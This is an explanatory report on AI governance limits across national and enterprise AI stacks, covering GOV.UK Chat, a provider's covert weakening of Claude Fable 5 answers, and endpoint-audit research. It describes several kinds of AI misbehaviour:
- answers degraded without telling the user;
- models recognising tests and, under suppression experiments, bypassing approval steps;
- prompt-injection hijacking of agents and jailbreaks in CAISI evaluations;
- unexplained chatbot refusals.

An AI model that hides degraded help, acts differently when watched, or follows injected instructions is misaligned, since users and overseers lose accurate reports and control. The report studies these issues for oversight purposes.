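# Limits of AI governance and safety approaches in national and enterprise AI stacks

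## What an AI stack is, and what evaluation, alignment and compliance each promise

An AI stack is the set of layers that an AI service depends on: energy and chips, cloud computing, a model, data, an application, and the people and rules that operate it all. Few organisations own every layer. Most governments and companies that use AI rely on a hosted model, which another firm trained and which that firm or a cloud company runs on its own machines. The organisation that develops and supplies a model is the provider, and the government body or company that uses it in its own work is the deployer. A deployer of a hosted model sends text over a network and gets text back, but never holds the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds.

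Deployers rely on tests of the model (evaluation), training that shapes its behaviour (alignment), and compliance with laws and standards. Each safeguard supports a different kind of conclusion, but people often treat success in one as evidence about another.

### The layers, through a tax question

Suppose a tax office lets citizens ask questions in plain English and has a hosted model write the replies. Britain has a very similar service, GOV.UK Chat, which officially launched in the government's phone app in May 2026. It belongs to the Government Digital Service rather than the tax authority, HMRC, but *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) named tax among the subjects in greatest demand. In a similar trial, the Canadian Digital Service (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, running on Microsoft's Canadian cloud, to answer questions for ten institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency.

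In the British service, a program searches some 80,000 pages of official guidance for passages relevant to the citizen's question. It sends those passages and the question to Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Claude drafts a reply, and the app shows it with links to the source pages. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from the British technology ministry, names the main suppliers. Ownership of each layer and the power to change it are divided roughly as follows.

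| Layer | Who owns it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and chips | Power companies, chip makers, Amazon | Those companies |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents accounts to the government | AWS changes the service; the government configures its accounts and can leave |
| Model | Anthropic | Only Anthropic can retrain it; the government can write instructions for it or pick another |
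| Data | The government owns the guidance; Anthropic holds the training data | Civil servants can correct the guidance, but not what Claude learned in training |
| Application | Government Digital Service | Government Digital Service |
| People and rules | Ministers, civil servants, Parliament; the suppliers, for their terms of use | The same parties, each for its own rules |

In the model row, the government has limited control. It can replace the model. According to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, the service first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude. The government can also keep its data from the developer. Cabinet Office's *Assist* describes another government tool that uses an Anthropic model through AWS, so that Anthropic never receives the data. This protects confidentiality but doesn't let officials inspect the model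 or alter its training.

A company's stack has the same layers, but it gets most of them through contracts. A bank can run some models on its own premises and sign with two cloud firms, but it has no say over chip exports or where power stations go. *AI As A Strategic Asset* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman's advice to boards, therefore treats the stack as a matter of risk, in which the board decides which links in the chain the business must control and which dependencies it can tolerate. A state can also legislate, fund industries and bargain with other states, but it has more to look after. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) counts eight national layers, including internet connectivity, education and cybersecurity. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power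 at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, so almost every other country also relies largely on contracts for the lower layers of its stack.

### What each safeguard establishes

Model evaluation means testing what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The provider does most of this before release and reports it in a system card, a document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Government institutes and independent laboratories examine some models, and a careful deployer tests the finished service. GOV.UK Chat scored 90% for accuracy in its final tests, according to *Government launches AI chatbot*, an article from the British consumer organisation Which?. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users also made 508 attempts during two pilots to trick the system into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and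 that all of them failed. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no success in 508 attempts would be (1 − *p*)^508, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. The pilot results are therefore compatible with a weakness that lets through about one attempt in 170, assuming future attackers are no more skilled than the pilot users. A good evaluation result shows only that a particular version, under particular instructions, did well on a particular set of tests. A deployer that swaps the model, or whose provider updates it, has to test again.

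Alignment is the training and instructions meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, including what it refuses. The provider's staff describe how they want the model to behave, gather or generate examples, and adjust the weights until it behaves that way more reliably. Many providers add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. The deployer then adds its own instructions and filters. When Which? writer Ruby Flanagan asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, it refused several times. One refusal cited GOV.UK's content guidelines, and the others said only that it could not advise or answer. Those unexplained refusals might have come from Anthropic's training or from the government's rules, and a citizen has no way to tell which. A well-aligned model should mostly do what its developer wanted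 in situations that resemble its training and testing, but what the developer wanted may not be what a tax office needs.

A compliance regime consists of laws, standards and audits that require an organisation to document, assess and oversee its AI systems. Staff of the provider or deployer write the risk assessment, keep the logs and name the people in charge; a regulator, a hired auditor or sometimes only the organisation itself checks that they did. A clean result entitles one to conclude that the required processes existed when somebody looked. It is weak evidence about whether the next answer on rental income will be right. Three instruments come up again and again:

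- The EU AI Act (2024) is binding European law that places duties on providers and deployers according to the risk of the use.
- The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.
- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, against which outside auditors can issue certificates.

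### Answering for a system and controlling it

Accountability exists where an identifiable party must explain an outcome to someone entitled to ask, and bears consequences for it. Sovereign control is a state's or organisation's power to inspect, change, keep running or stop a system without another party's consent. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty (ownership, jurisdiction, access) from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe, decide, validate and execute across the stack. The definition above is closer to operational sovereignty, because owning a server gives little control if the owner cannot change what runs on it.

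The people accountable for an AI system often don't control it. In November 2025 the British government faced a parliamentary question about whether it had assessed the risk of using a model whose developer had unlawfully accessed copyright-protected works. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that officials had carried out risk assessments, according to the exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). She was answering for training data that British officials had not selected and could not remove.

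Conversely, a tax office could have sovereign control over an AI system without anyone being accountable for it. The office could install an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, on its own machines, and retrain it or switch it off without asking permission. Yet there might be no official who signs off the answers, no law that gives citizens a route to complain, and only an on-screen notice telling everyone to check the answers themselves.

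GOV.UK Chat meets half the definition, even though it runs on someone else's model, because the people who explain it are not the people who pay for its errors. Ministers explain it to Parliament, but a taxpayer who follows a wrong answer still owes the tax and may also face a penalty. HMRC may be bound by its own incorrect advice only where it was reasonable to rely on that advice and where enforcing the law would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. Which? thinks an AI error is unlikely to get a penalty overturned, because the app repeatedly tells people to double-check its answers.

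Canada offers a useful comparison because generative AI did not cause the errors there. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* found that the tax agency's call centres failed to give callers timely and accurate information. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) reports the audit's worst figures. Fewer than one in five callers with questions about personal income tax got an accurate response from a live agent, and Charlie, a chatbot that followed fixed rules, was right about a third of the time. These tests differ from the British ones, so their results should not be ranked against the 90% figure. The public learned of the Canadian errors because an outside auditor had the right to question the agency.

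### The quarrel over "AI sovereignty"

Politicians and vendors mostly use "AI sovereignty" more loosely than the definition of sovereign control above. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (Stanford HAI, 2026) sorts out the competing uses. On the hard reading, a country is sovereign when every component of its stack is domestic. On the soft reading, it still depends on foreign components but retains some strategic control and regulatory leverage over them. Companies usually mean operational control, which involves running AI on their own premises, controlling their data and models, and not depending on a vendor. The meaning also changes with the layer. "Compute sovereignty" can refer to where a data centre is located, who owns it or who supplies its chips, so the same data centre can count as sovereign by one criterion but not another. Goals can also conflict, since a rule that keeps data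 inside the country may strengthen regulators but hamper international research. Stanford HAI recommends that governments specify why they want less dependence and at which layer.

Some of the vagueness helps sellers. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, defined sovereign AI as a nation's capacity to produce AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". *Sovereign remedies* (Ray, 2025) lists this among several competing definitions. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* (consensusdrift) reports that in February 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told governments they could have sovereign capability now by adopting the best of the American stack. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) surveys what American firms sell under the label and finds that the products often change the form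 of dependence on those firms without ending it.

CSET compared the United States, China, France, India and Singapore, and concluded that real stacks are hybrids, so policymakers need a language for "partial sovereignty" rather than an all-or-nothing framing. India develops its own language models but relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for much of its cloud. France backs the model developer Mistral, which is building European data centres with Nvidia. Singapore uses both American and Chinese technology while keeping control of governance, data and applications. The idea of a spectrum seems plainly right as a description, but it is a less reliable guide to how much control a country has, because control doesn't simply add up across layers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* argues that a loss of sovereignty at any layer limits effective control at every layer above it. If so, an Indian model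 on an American cloud is much less sovereign than a count of domestic layers would suggest.

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop held by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, suggests replacing "sovereignty" with "AI agency", meaning a country's ability to execute choices in line with its national interests. It prefers this term because full self-sufficiency is widely seen as unfeasible, and countries seem to want to secure their interests in a field that two powers dominate. Belli keeps the word "sovereignty" but uses it in a similar sense, judging it by whether a state can switch providers, impose conditions, adapt technologies and take part in making the rules. Both set a goal that a middling country could achieve, which is a large advantage. The best objection is Stanford HAI's warning that the softer notion may create a false sense of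 security, since vendors ultimately keep the strategic leverage. The memo itself records foreign alarm about an American "kill switch" after Washington blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model.

How one judges GOV.UK Chat depends on the terms one uses. The UK government exercised agency in Belli's sense when it moved the service from one developer's model to another's. *UK government’s flawed chatbot sows doubt around AI sovereignty and trust* (Hersey, 2025) describes the pilot as a sovereignty effort that apparently ended in a chatbot running entirely on American technology, hosted in Ireland. Both descriptions are fair. Being able to switch is useful against a supplier that raises its prices or lets quality slip, but much less useful against a government with power over both suppliers.

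One can make progress without settling the word. Donahoe and Komaitis (2026), in *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards*, ask who bears risk, who can intervene when a system fails and who can exit. Adding the three safeguards to that list gives four questions for any particular deployment:

1. What did anyone check, and on which version of the system?
2. Who set the behaviour, through training, instructions, filters or contract terms?
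3. Who answered when something went wrong, to whom, and at what cost to themselves?
4. Who could stop the system, and who could keep it running if another party wanted it stopped?

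## A hosted model that gave some users weaker answers without telling them

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude models write the replies in GOV.UK Chat, released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had offered to the public. Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) covers both Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Anthropic gave a small number of vetted partners Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, and everyone else Fable 5, with extra safety classifiers. When a classifier flagged a request as involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), the system passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user.

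Anthropic treated requests about building frontier AI differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduced the original passage on these requests, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Its examples were pipelines for a model's initial training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. According to the passage, Fable 5 would still answer such requests under its own name, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful without telling the user. The passage listed three methods for doing this.

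Prompt modification changes the text before the model reads it. For example, when a user asks how to speed up a training run, software might add an instruction that the user never sees, such as one to keep the answer general. A steering vector changes the numbers inside the model. Each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and engineers can add a fixed list to it to push the output in some direction, such as towards vagueness. The "parameter-efficient" fine-tuning that Anthropic mentioned usually means training a small set of additional weights to work alongside the original ones. The provider can switch these on or off for each request, so two customers who ask for the same model by name may get answers from different weights.

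Anthropic estimated that these measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried about speeding up other developers building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude. It argued that technical enforcement would also hold back the people most willing to break those terms.

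### The backlash and the reversal

People learned of the safeguard by reading the card. Researchers protested on social media within hours of the release, and Goldman (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to tools for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that laboratories hype safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai said that Anthropic's own staff could still use the model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated.

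Anthropic backed down on 10 June. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes a spokesperson's statement that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The article mistakenly describes the original safeguard as a switch to a weaker model, which is how the replacement works. The original safeguard altered Fable itself. The company apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction. It rewrote the card on 11 June and noted the change in the changelog.

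Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation to developers. The company said a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly with very few false positives.

Under the new arrangement, users of Anthropic's own apps see which model answered. Other companies' programs reach the model through an interface called the API, which by default blocks a flagged request and returns a coded reason instead of switching models. Developers can choose automatic fallback to another model, and the API response then shows that it happened. A citizen using a government's chat app would therefore learn of a fallback only if the government's developers chose to disclose it.

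Anthropic explained itself to customers and the press within about a day, and its reputation suffered. The complaints came from researchers with large audiences. A deployer without a large audience would have had to rely on its contract.

### One set of weights, several sets of scores

An evaluation of a hosted model covers only the configuration tested, which includes classifiers and tools as well as weights and instructions. The deployer can see only the parts it supplies and can't freeze the rest. Anthropic replaced the Fable 5 safeguard within days without changing the model's name, and its changelog lists no new benchmark runs afterwards. A change that affects 0.03% of traffic probably doesn't change benchmark scores, but customers had to take that on trust.

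The visible classifiers did change test scores. Anthropic chose for each test whether to run Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and labelled which one it used. The table gives some of its results in per cent.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
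| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 59.0 | not given | 49.8 |
| BioMysteryBench, hard set (biology) | 46.1 | not given | 40 |

On Terminal-Bench, the classifiers interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts and passed the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points on that test, while Fable 5, the public version, beat it by 1.6. The safeguards barely lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro. A buyer who read only the Mythos 5 results would therefore have a roughly accurate view of the public model's coding performance on SWE-bench Pro but would overestimate it on Terminal-Bench. One of the classifiers covers biology, but the summary gives no biology score for the public model.

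The safety tests show the same split. In Anthropic's main behavioural audit, an AI investigator tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model. Anthropic ran about 2,900 of these investigations on Mythos 5 without its safeguards. It ran a lighter version with the safeguards on, consisting of about 440 investigations, all aimed at misuse. In over half of those conversations, Fable 5 handed requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 seemed less open to misuse than other recent Claude models by this measure, but the result reflects the combined behaviour of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and the switch between them.

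A danger assessment should start with the model without its classifiers, because anyone who gets past them or steals the weights has access to its full capability. Some of the biological tests used an earlier version of the model whose training to refuse harmful requests had been removed. Anthropic said it expected that version to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities to the final one, though it hadn't compared the two directly. Testing this way is sensible for estimating the worst case, but a ministry can learn little from it about the quality of the service it is buying.

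Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again covers one model in two configurations with different safeguards.

### How many prompts it would take

A customer testing Fable 5 would have needed about 10,000 prompts for a 95% chance of triggering the hidden safeguard at least once. This assumes prompts drawn at random from all Fable 5 traffic, each with a 0.0003 chance of triggering the weakening. The chance that *n* prompts all miss it is (1 − 0.0003)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9997. A test with 508 prompts, the number of attempts that users made to trick GOV.UK Chat in its pilots, would have had a 14% chance of including at least one weakened answer.

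The tester must then recognise a weakened answer. On a hard engineering question, it looks much like the mediocre answers that models often give anyway. If a reviewer spotted one weakened answer in ten, the number of prompts needed would rise to about 100,000, and the reviewer would also have to sort through all the ordinary bad answers.

But no customer's prompts are a random sample of all traffic. A tax office tests the model with tax questions. It could ask a million of them without triggering a classifier that looks for chip design, and its users wouldn't trigger it either, so this safeguard hardly matters for the tax office.

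An organisation in the targeted field would have been much more likely to get a weakened answer. If all the weakened answers went to 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, 30% of their answers would have been weakened. Nine prompts would then give a 95% chance of getting at least one. Such organisations probably use the model more heavily than most. If they sent 1% of all traffic, the rate would be 3%, and they would need about 99 prompts for the same chance. In either case they would get weakened answers regularly, but would have no full-strength answers to compare them with.

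Anthropic's examples cover work that anyone training a large model or designing AI chips would do, including governments trying to depend less on American suppliers. As one reason for the safeguards, the company's spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards keep Claude from eroding that lead, for instance by optimising adversaries' chips. A state outside that group that asks a hosted American model for help with its own chips is therefore relying on a supplier with a declared reason to hold back. The 0.03% average reveals very little about that state's position.

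### Audits of what an endpoint serves

Since 2024 researchers have worked on a neighbouring problem, which is whether an endpoint (the network address where a provider answers requests for a given model) really serves the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated it as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model, P, and to the endpoint, Q, and collects the answers. A function *k* counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, or word fragment. For each prompt the test estimates

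average *k* within P + average *k* within Q − 2 × average *k* between P and Q.

If both serve the same model, answers match across the two samples about as often as within them, and the result is close to zero. A large value is evidence that the models differ.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% in a trial on watermarking and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven deviated from the weights that Meta had released. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through the training examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It could therefore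 have detected one of Anthropic's three methods if Anthropic had applied that method to every user.

Later work found detection harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the same test on smaller models in quantised form and found that its power was usually close to 5%, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. The study also found large differences between copies of the same model at reputable hosts, because their serving software differed. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) noted that a dishonest provider can learn to spot unusual audit prompts and send those to the genuine model. The paper's own test takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and checks where it ranks among many answers from a reference copy.

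A cheat can also swap the model on only a fraction ε of requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and writes the mixture as Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, where R is the cheaper substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026), an October preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed for small ε. The auditor runs each returned answer through its own copy of the advertised model and computes

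*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²,

where *s* is how surprising each token was to the model, *H* is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and σ² is the variance. Honest providers use different settings, which shift a whole batch of answers together. The auditor therefore adjusts one setting, the temperature (which controls randomness), until the batch centres on zero, and then counts the answers that still have *z* above 3.

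With 200 requests, costing under 16 cents in API charges, this method raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on any of 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two older tests detected nothing at that rate once adjusted for honest differences in settings. The new method also detected nothing at that rate when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with longer answers. Even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes, it detected this only 7% of the time. This result is the most relevant to a subtle change by a developer. At Fable 5's rate of 0.03%, a batch of 200 random requests would contain a weakened answer only about 6% of the time.

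Most of this research is designed to catch a middleman who cheats to save money, and it relies on an honest reference, so even a much more sensitive test would have targeted the wrong party. *API-TAIL* needs the model's weights, which no customer of a closed model has. *KBF* (2026) compares a suspect reseller with the developer's official API, but in the Fable 5 case the official API itself gave the weakened answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* excludes changes in reasoning effort because a reseller earns nothing extra from them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) comes closer to a customer's real situation because it uses only the reasoning summaries that hosted services show, but it still tests whether the provider swapped in another model.

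Gao and colleagues offer one method that a customer of a closed model can use, which is to compare an endpoint's current outputs with its outputs from an earlier date. A deployer that reruns a fixed set of its own prompts every week can detect a change if the prompts touch the part that changed. With Fable 5, the deployer would have had no earlier version without the hidden safeguard to compare with, because the safeguard was there from the first day.

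### Models that recognise a test

Like a provider, a model may treat an audit differently from ordinary use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had high rates of evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model is treating a situation as a test. In one hospital simulation, a system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner with no pharmacist on duty. In its written reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the evaluation would be.

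Models don't always write down their suspicion that they are being tested, so Anthropic also used probes of the model's internal activity, a tool that translates that activity into words, and a follow-up question about how likely the conversation was to be a test. All three methods gave high readings across the behavioural audit, but they agreed only weakly, which could mean that there are several kinds of test awareness or that the methods are poor. Scenarios built from real coding sessions inside Anthropic gave the lowest readings, though two of the three methods could still distinguish them from real sessions.

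To check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed an internal pattern associated with acting differently under observation. It used 200 scenarios, weighted towards those in which the model often mentioned being tested. With the pattern suppressed, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. The overall effect was modest, with the largest increases in accepting claims of authority that the model couldn't verify and in getting around approval steps. The result is suggestive at best, because suppressing two related patterns had a smaller effect and some meaningless control patterns changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount.

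Anthropic remains fairly confident in its tests, partly because earlier models behaved in real use much as testing had predicted. That is reasonable evidence, but it concerns past models. The worrying detail for deployers is where the effect was largest, because an office that lets an AI agent take actions relies on approval steps and checks of authority to control it. Deployers do have one advantage over outside testers, which is that they hold real cases, and a test made from real cases is harder for a model to recognise.

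### The critique and the replies

In his longer attack, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert starts from the premise that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is misaligned by definition. He also calls Anthropic inconsistent for telling users about its restrictions in biology and cybersecurity but hiding the one on AI research, and infers that the hidden restriction served mainly to protect the company's lead. That inference is shaky because Anthropic said that a hidden safeguard is quicker to build and catches fewer innocent requests, and both motives could have played a part.

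A more general critique doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. It holds that testing a hosted model can't assure a deployer of what it will receive, because the provider can alter the model's answers to chosen requests, the deployer can't detect this, and some provider will eventually have a reason to do it. The Fable 5 case establishes the first premise. The arithmetic and the audit studies support the second, at least for small, well-targeted changes. The third is a forecast, which Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* supports by noting that governments have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech and could press AI companies to do the same. A provider could in principle target such a change at one political party or one person.

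Anthropic disclosed the policy in a public document on the day of release. This answers the charge of secrecy fairly well, and the quick backlash suggests that the disclosure worked. But users who knew that Anthropic weakened some answers still couldn't tell whether it had weakened the one they received. An engineer whose training run fails needs to know whether to suspect her own code, the model's ordinary limits or the provider.

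The same uncertainty weakens the reply that only a tiny share was affected. Once people in a field know that some answers are deliberately poor, they have reason to doubt all of them, including the unaltered ones. The 0.03% figure was also the company's own estimate.

The strongest of these replies is about probing. If a system announces every block, an adversary can rephrase a request until the announcement stops. Hiding the safeguard removes that signal for adversaries, but also for auditors and wrongly flagged researchers. The argument should also apply most strongly to biological weapons and hacking, yet Anthropic chose visible safeguards for those areas from the start. When it announced the visible replacement, however, the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

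*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons, including competitive ones, to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, but that doing so covertly was a serious mistake, which the company fixed within 48 hours. That judgement of Anthropic seems about right, but deployers still face the same risk because Anthropic can still weaken the model's answers, with or without disclosure.

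### Pledges, pinned versions and attested hardware

Forethought's main point is that the hidden safeguard changed the finished system's alignment without any change to the document Anthropic trains Claude on. Under that document, which Anthropic calls a constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The safeguard made the system give some users weaker answers without telling them. Forethought therefore wants companies to publish "system specs" covering everything that shapes an answer, and to pledge not to use hidden interventions. Employees who saw a breach could then justifiably blow the whistle, and outside verification would come later.

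Forethought's version of such a pledge rules out "undisclosed" interventions that apply only under certain conditions, but Anthropic had disclosed this one. Forethought acknowledges this gap and asks for some standard of prominence, so that a paragraph deep in a long document wouldn't count as disclosure. A stronger rule would require notice with every altered answer. Anthropic's replacement already works much like this, and a deployer can now count flagged requests in its own logs instead of running 10,000 test prompts. A government with enough buying power could write that rule into its contract. It would still have to trust the provider to flag every intervention, and Forethought itself calls the protection that pledges give "rather weak".

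Version pinning means that a deployer asks for a fixed, dated version of a model instead of the newest one. It protects against routine upgrades, a common cause of drift, and makes the weekly rerun of test prompts easier to interpret. But the provider can still change the classifiers and hidden instructions around the model. A customer pinned to Fable 5 in the second week of June would have kept the same model while the safeguard changed from hidden to visible. Pinning also doesn't oblige anyone to keep the model running, as customers found days later when the American government had Fable 5 withdrawn.

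Hardware attestation is meant to prove which software is running. Some processors can run software in a sealed area, compute a digital fingerprint of what they have loaded, and sign it with a key that the chip maker built in. The customer compares this fingerprint with that of the tested version. A match shows that the same weights and code are running, provided that the sealed area contains everything on the path from question to answer. If a classifier outside it rewrites the prompt first, the signature will still be valid even though the answer is weaker. A match also doesn't show that the tested version was any good. If that version included a rule for weakening certain answers, a match would confirm that the rule was still in place.

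Somebody therefore has to examine the configuration itself. This raises Anthropic's concern about probing, because a provider that published its safeguards in full would help people evade them. An independent inspector could instead examine the whole configuration in confidence and publish only the fingerprint and a verdict. The deployer would then be relying on the inspector and the chip maker as well as the provider, but it could check for itself whether the configuration had changed and, if so, ask for a new inspection.

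## Adopting open-weight models made abroad: DeepSeek and South Korea's national model contest

A deployer that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines avoids most of the problems with Fable 5. No outside company can put a hidden classifier in front of the model or weaken its answers for chosen customers. The deployer can also check the file's hash at any time to confirm that the weights are the ones it tested. However, it still has to do most of the work of finding out how those weights behave.

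Governments and companies that adopt open-weight models will often be using Chinese ones. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American businesses already use Chinese models widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the leading American systems in performance. Governments have also backed them, sometimes indirectly. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched, which received money from a government programme and is built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. South Korea set out to avoid this by backing companies that would train their own models.

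### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Some of the most detailed public tests of these models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The centre has since become CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. Of the American models, only gpt-oss had downloadable weights.

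One group of tests covered the hijacking of agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. CAISI describes hijacking as an attack in which someone inserts malicious instructions into data that the agent will read. If a tax office let an agent sort its inbox, for example, an attacker could email it instructions to forward other people's tax returns. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked users' login details.

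CAISI also sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American ones.

The jailbreak result is the easiest of the three to interpret because it includes both rates. A ratio alone, such as "twelve times as likely", could describe an agent that fails 12% of the time against a rival's 1%, or one that fails 60% against a rival's 5%, and a deployer would treat those two agents very differently.

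Later evaluations make it hard to generalize about Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released that June. CAISI placed 31 publicly available hijacking attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models.

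GLM-5.2 refused less consistently. It refused most of a set of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working software exploits without the malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 behaved similarly on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated company network, and that it completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts.

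The political content of a model's answers depends heavily on the language of the question. CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A ministry that tests a model only in English could therefore miss most of the problem. These scores can't be compared with the September ones because CAISI had since enlarged its set of questions.

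CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier and cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The published evaluation covered ability and cost but included no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or political narratives, so a deployer moving from R1-0528 to V4 Pro can't tell from it whether the 2025 weaknesses remain.

### An evaluator with a side

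CAISI belongs to a government that is openly competing with China. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the 2025 results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political hit piece. He makes "uncensored" models, which refuse very little, so he also has a stake in the dispute, but several of his points are good.

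Hartford objects that outsiders cannot reproduce private benchmarks. This is true, but private tests prevent developers from training a model on the questions. V4 Pro was roughly level with two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's suite, which included unpublished tests. Hartford also complains that CAISI looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias. That seems right, and it matters to a third country, which may want to avoid both.

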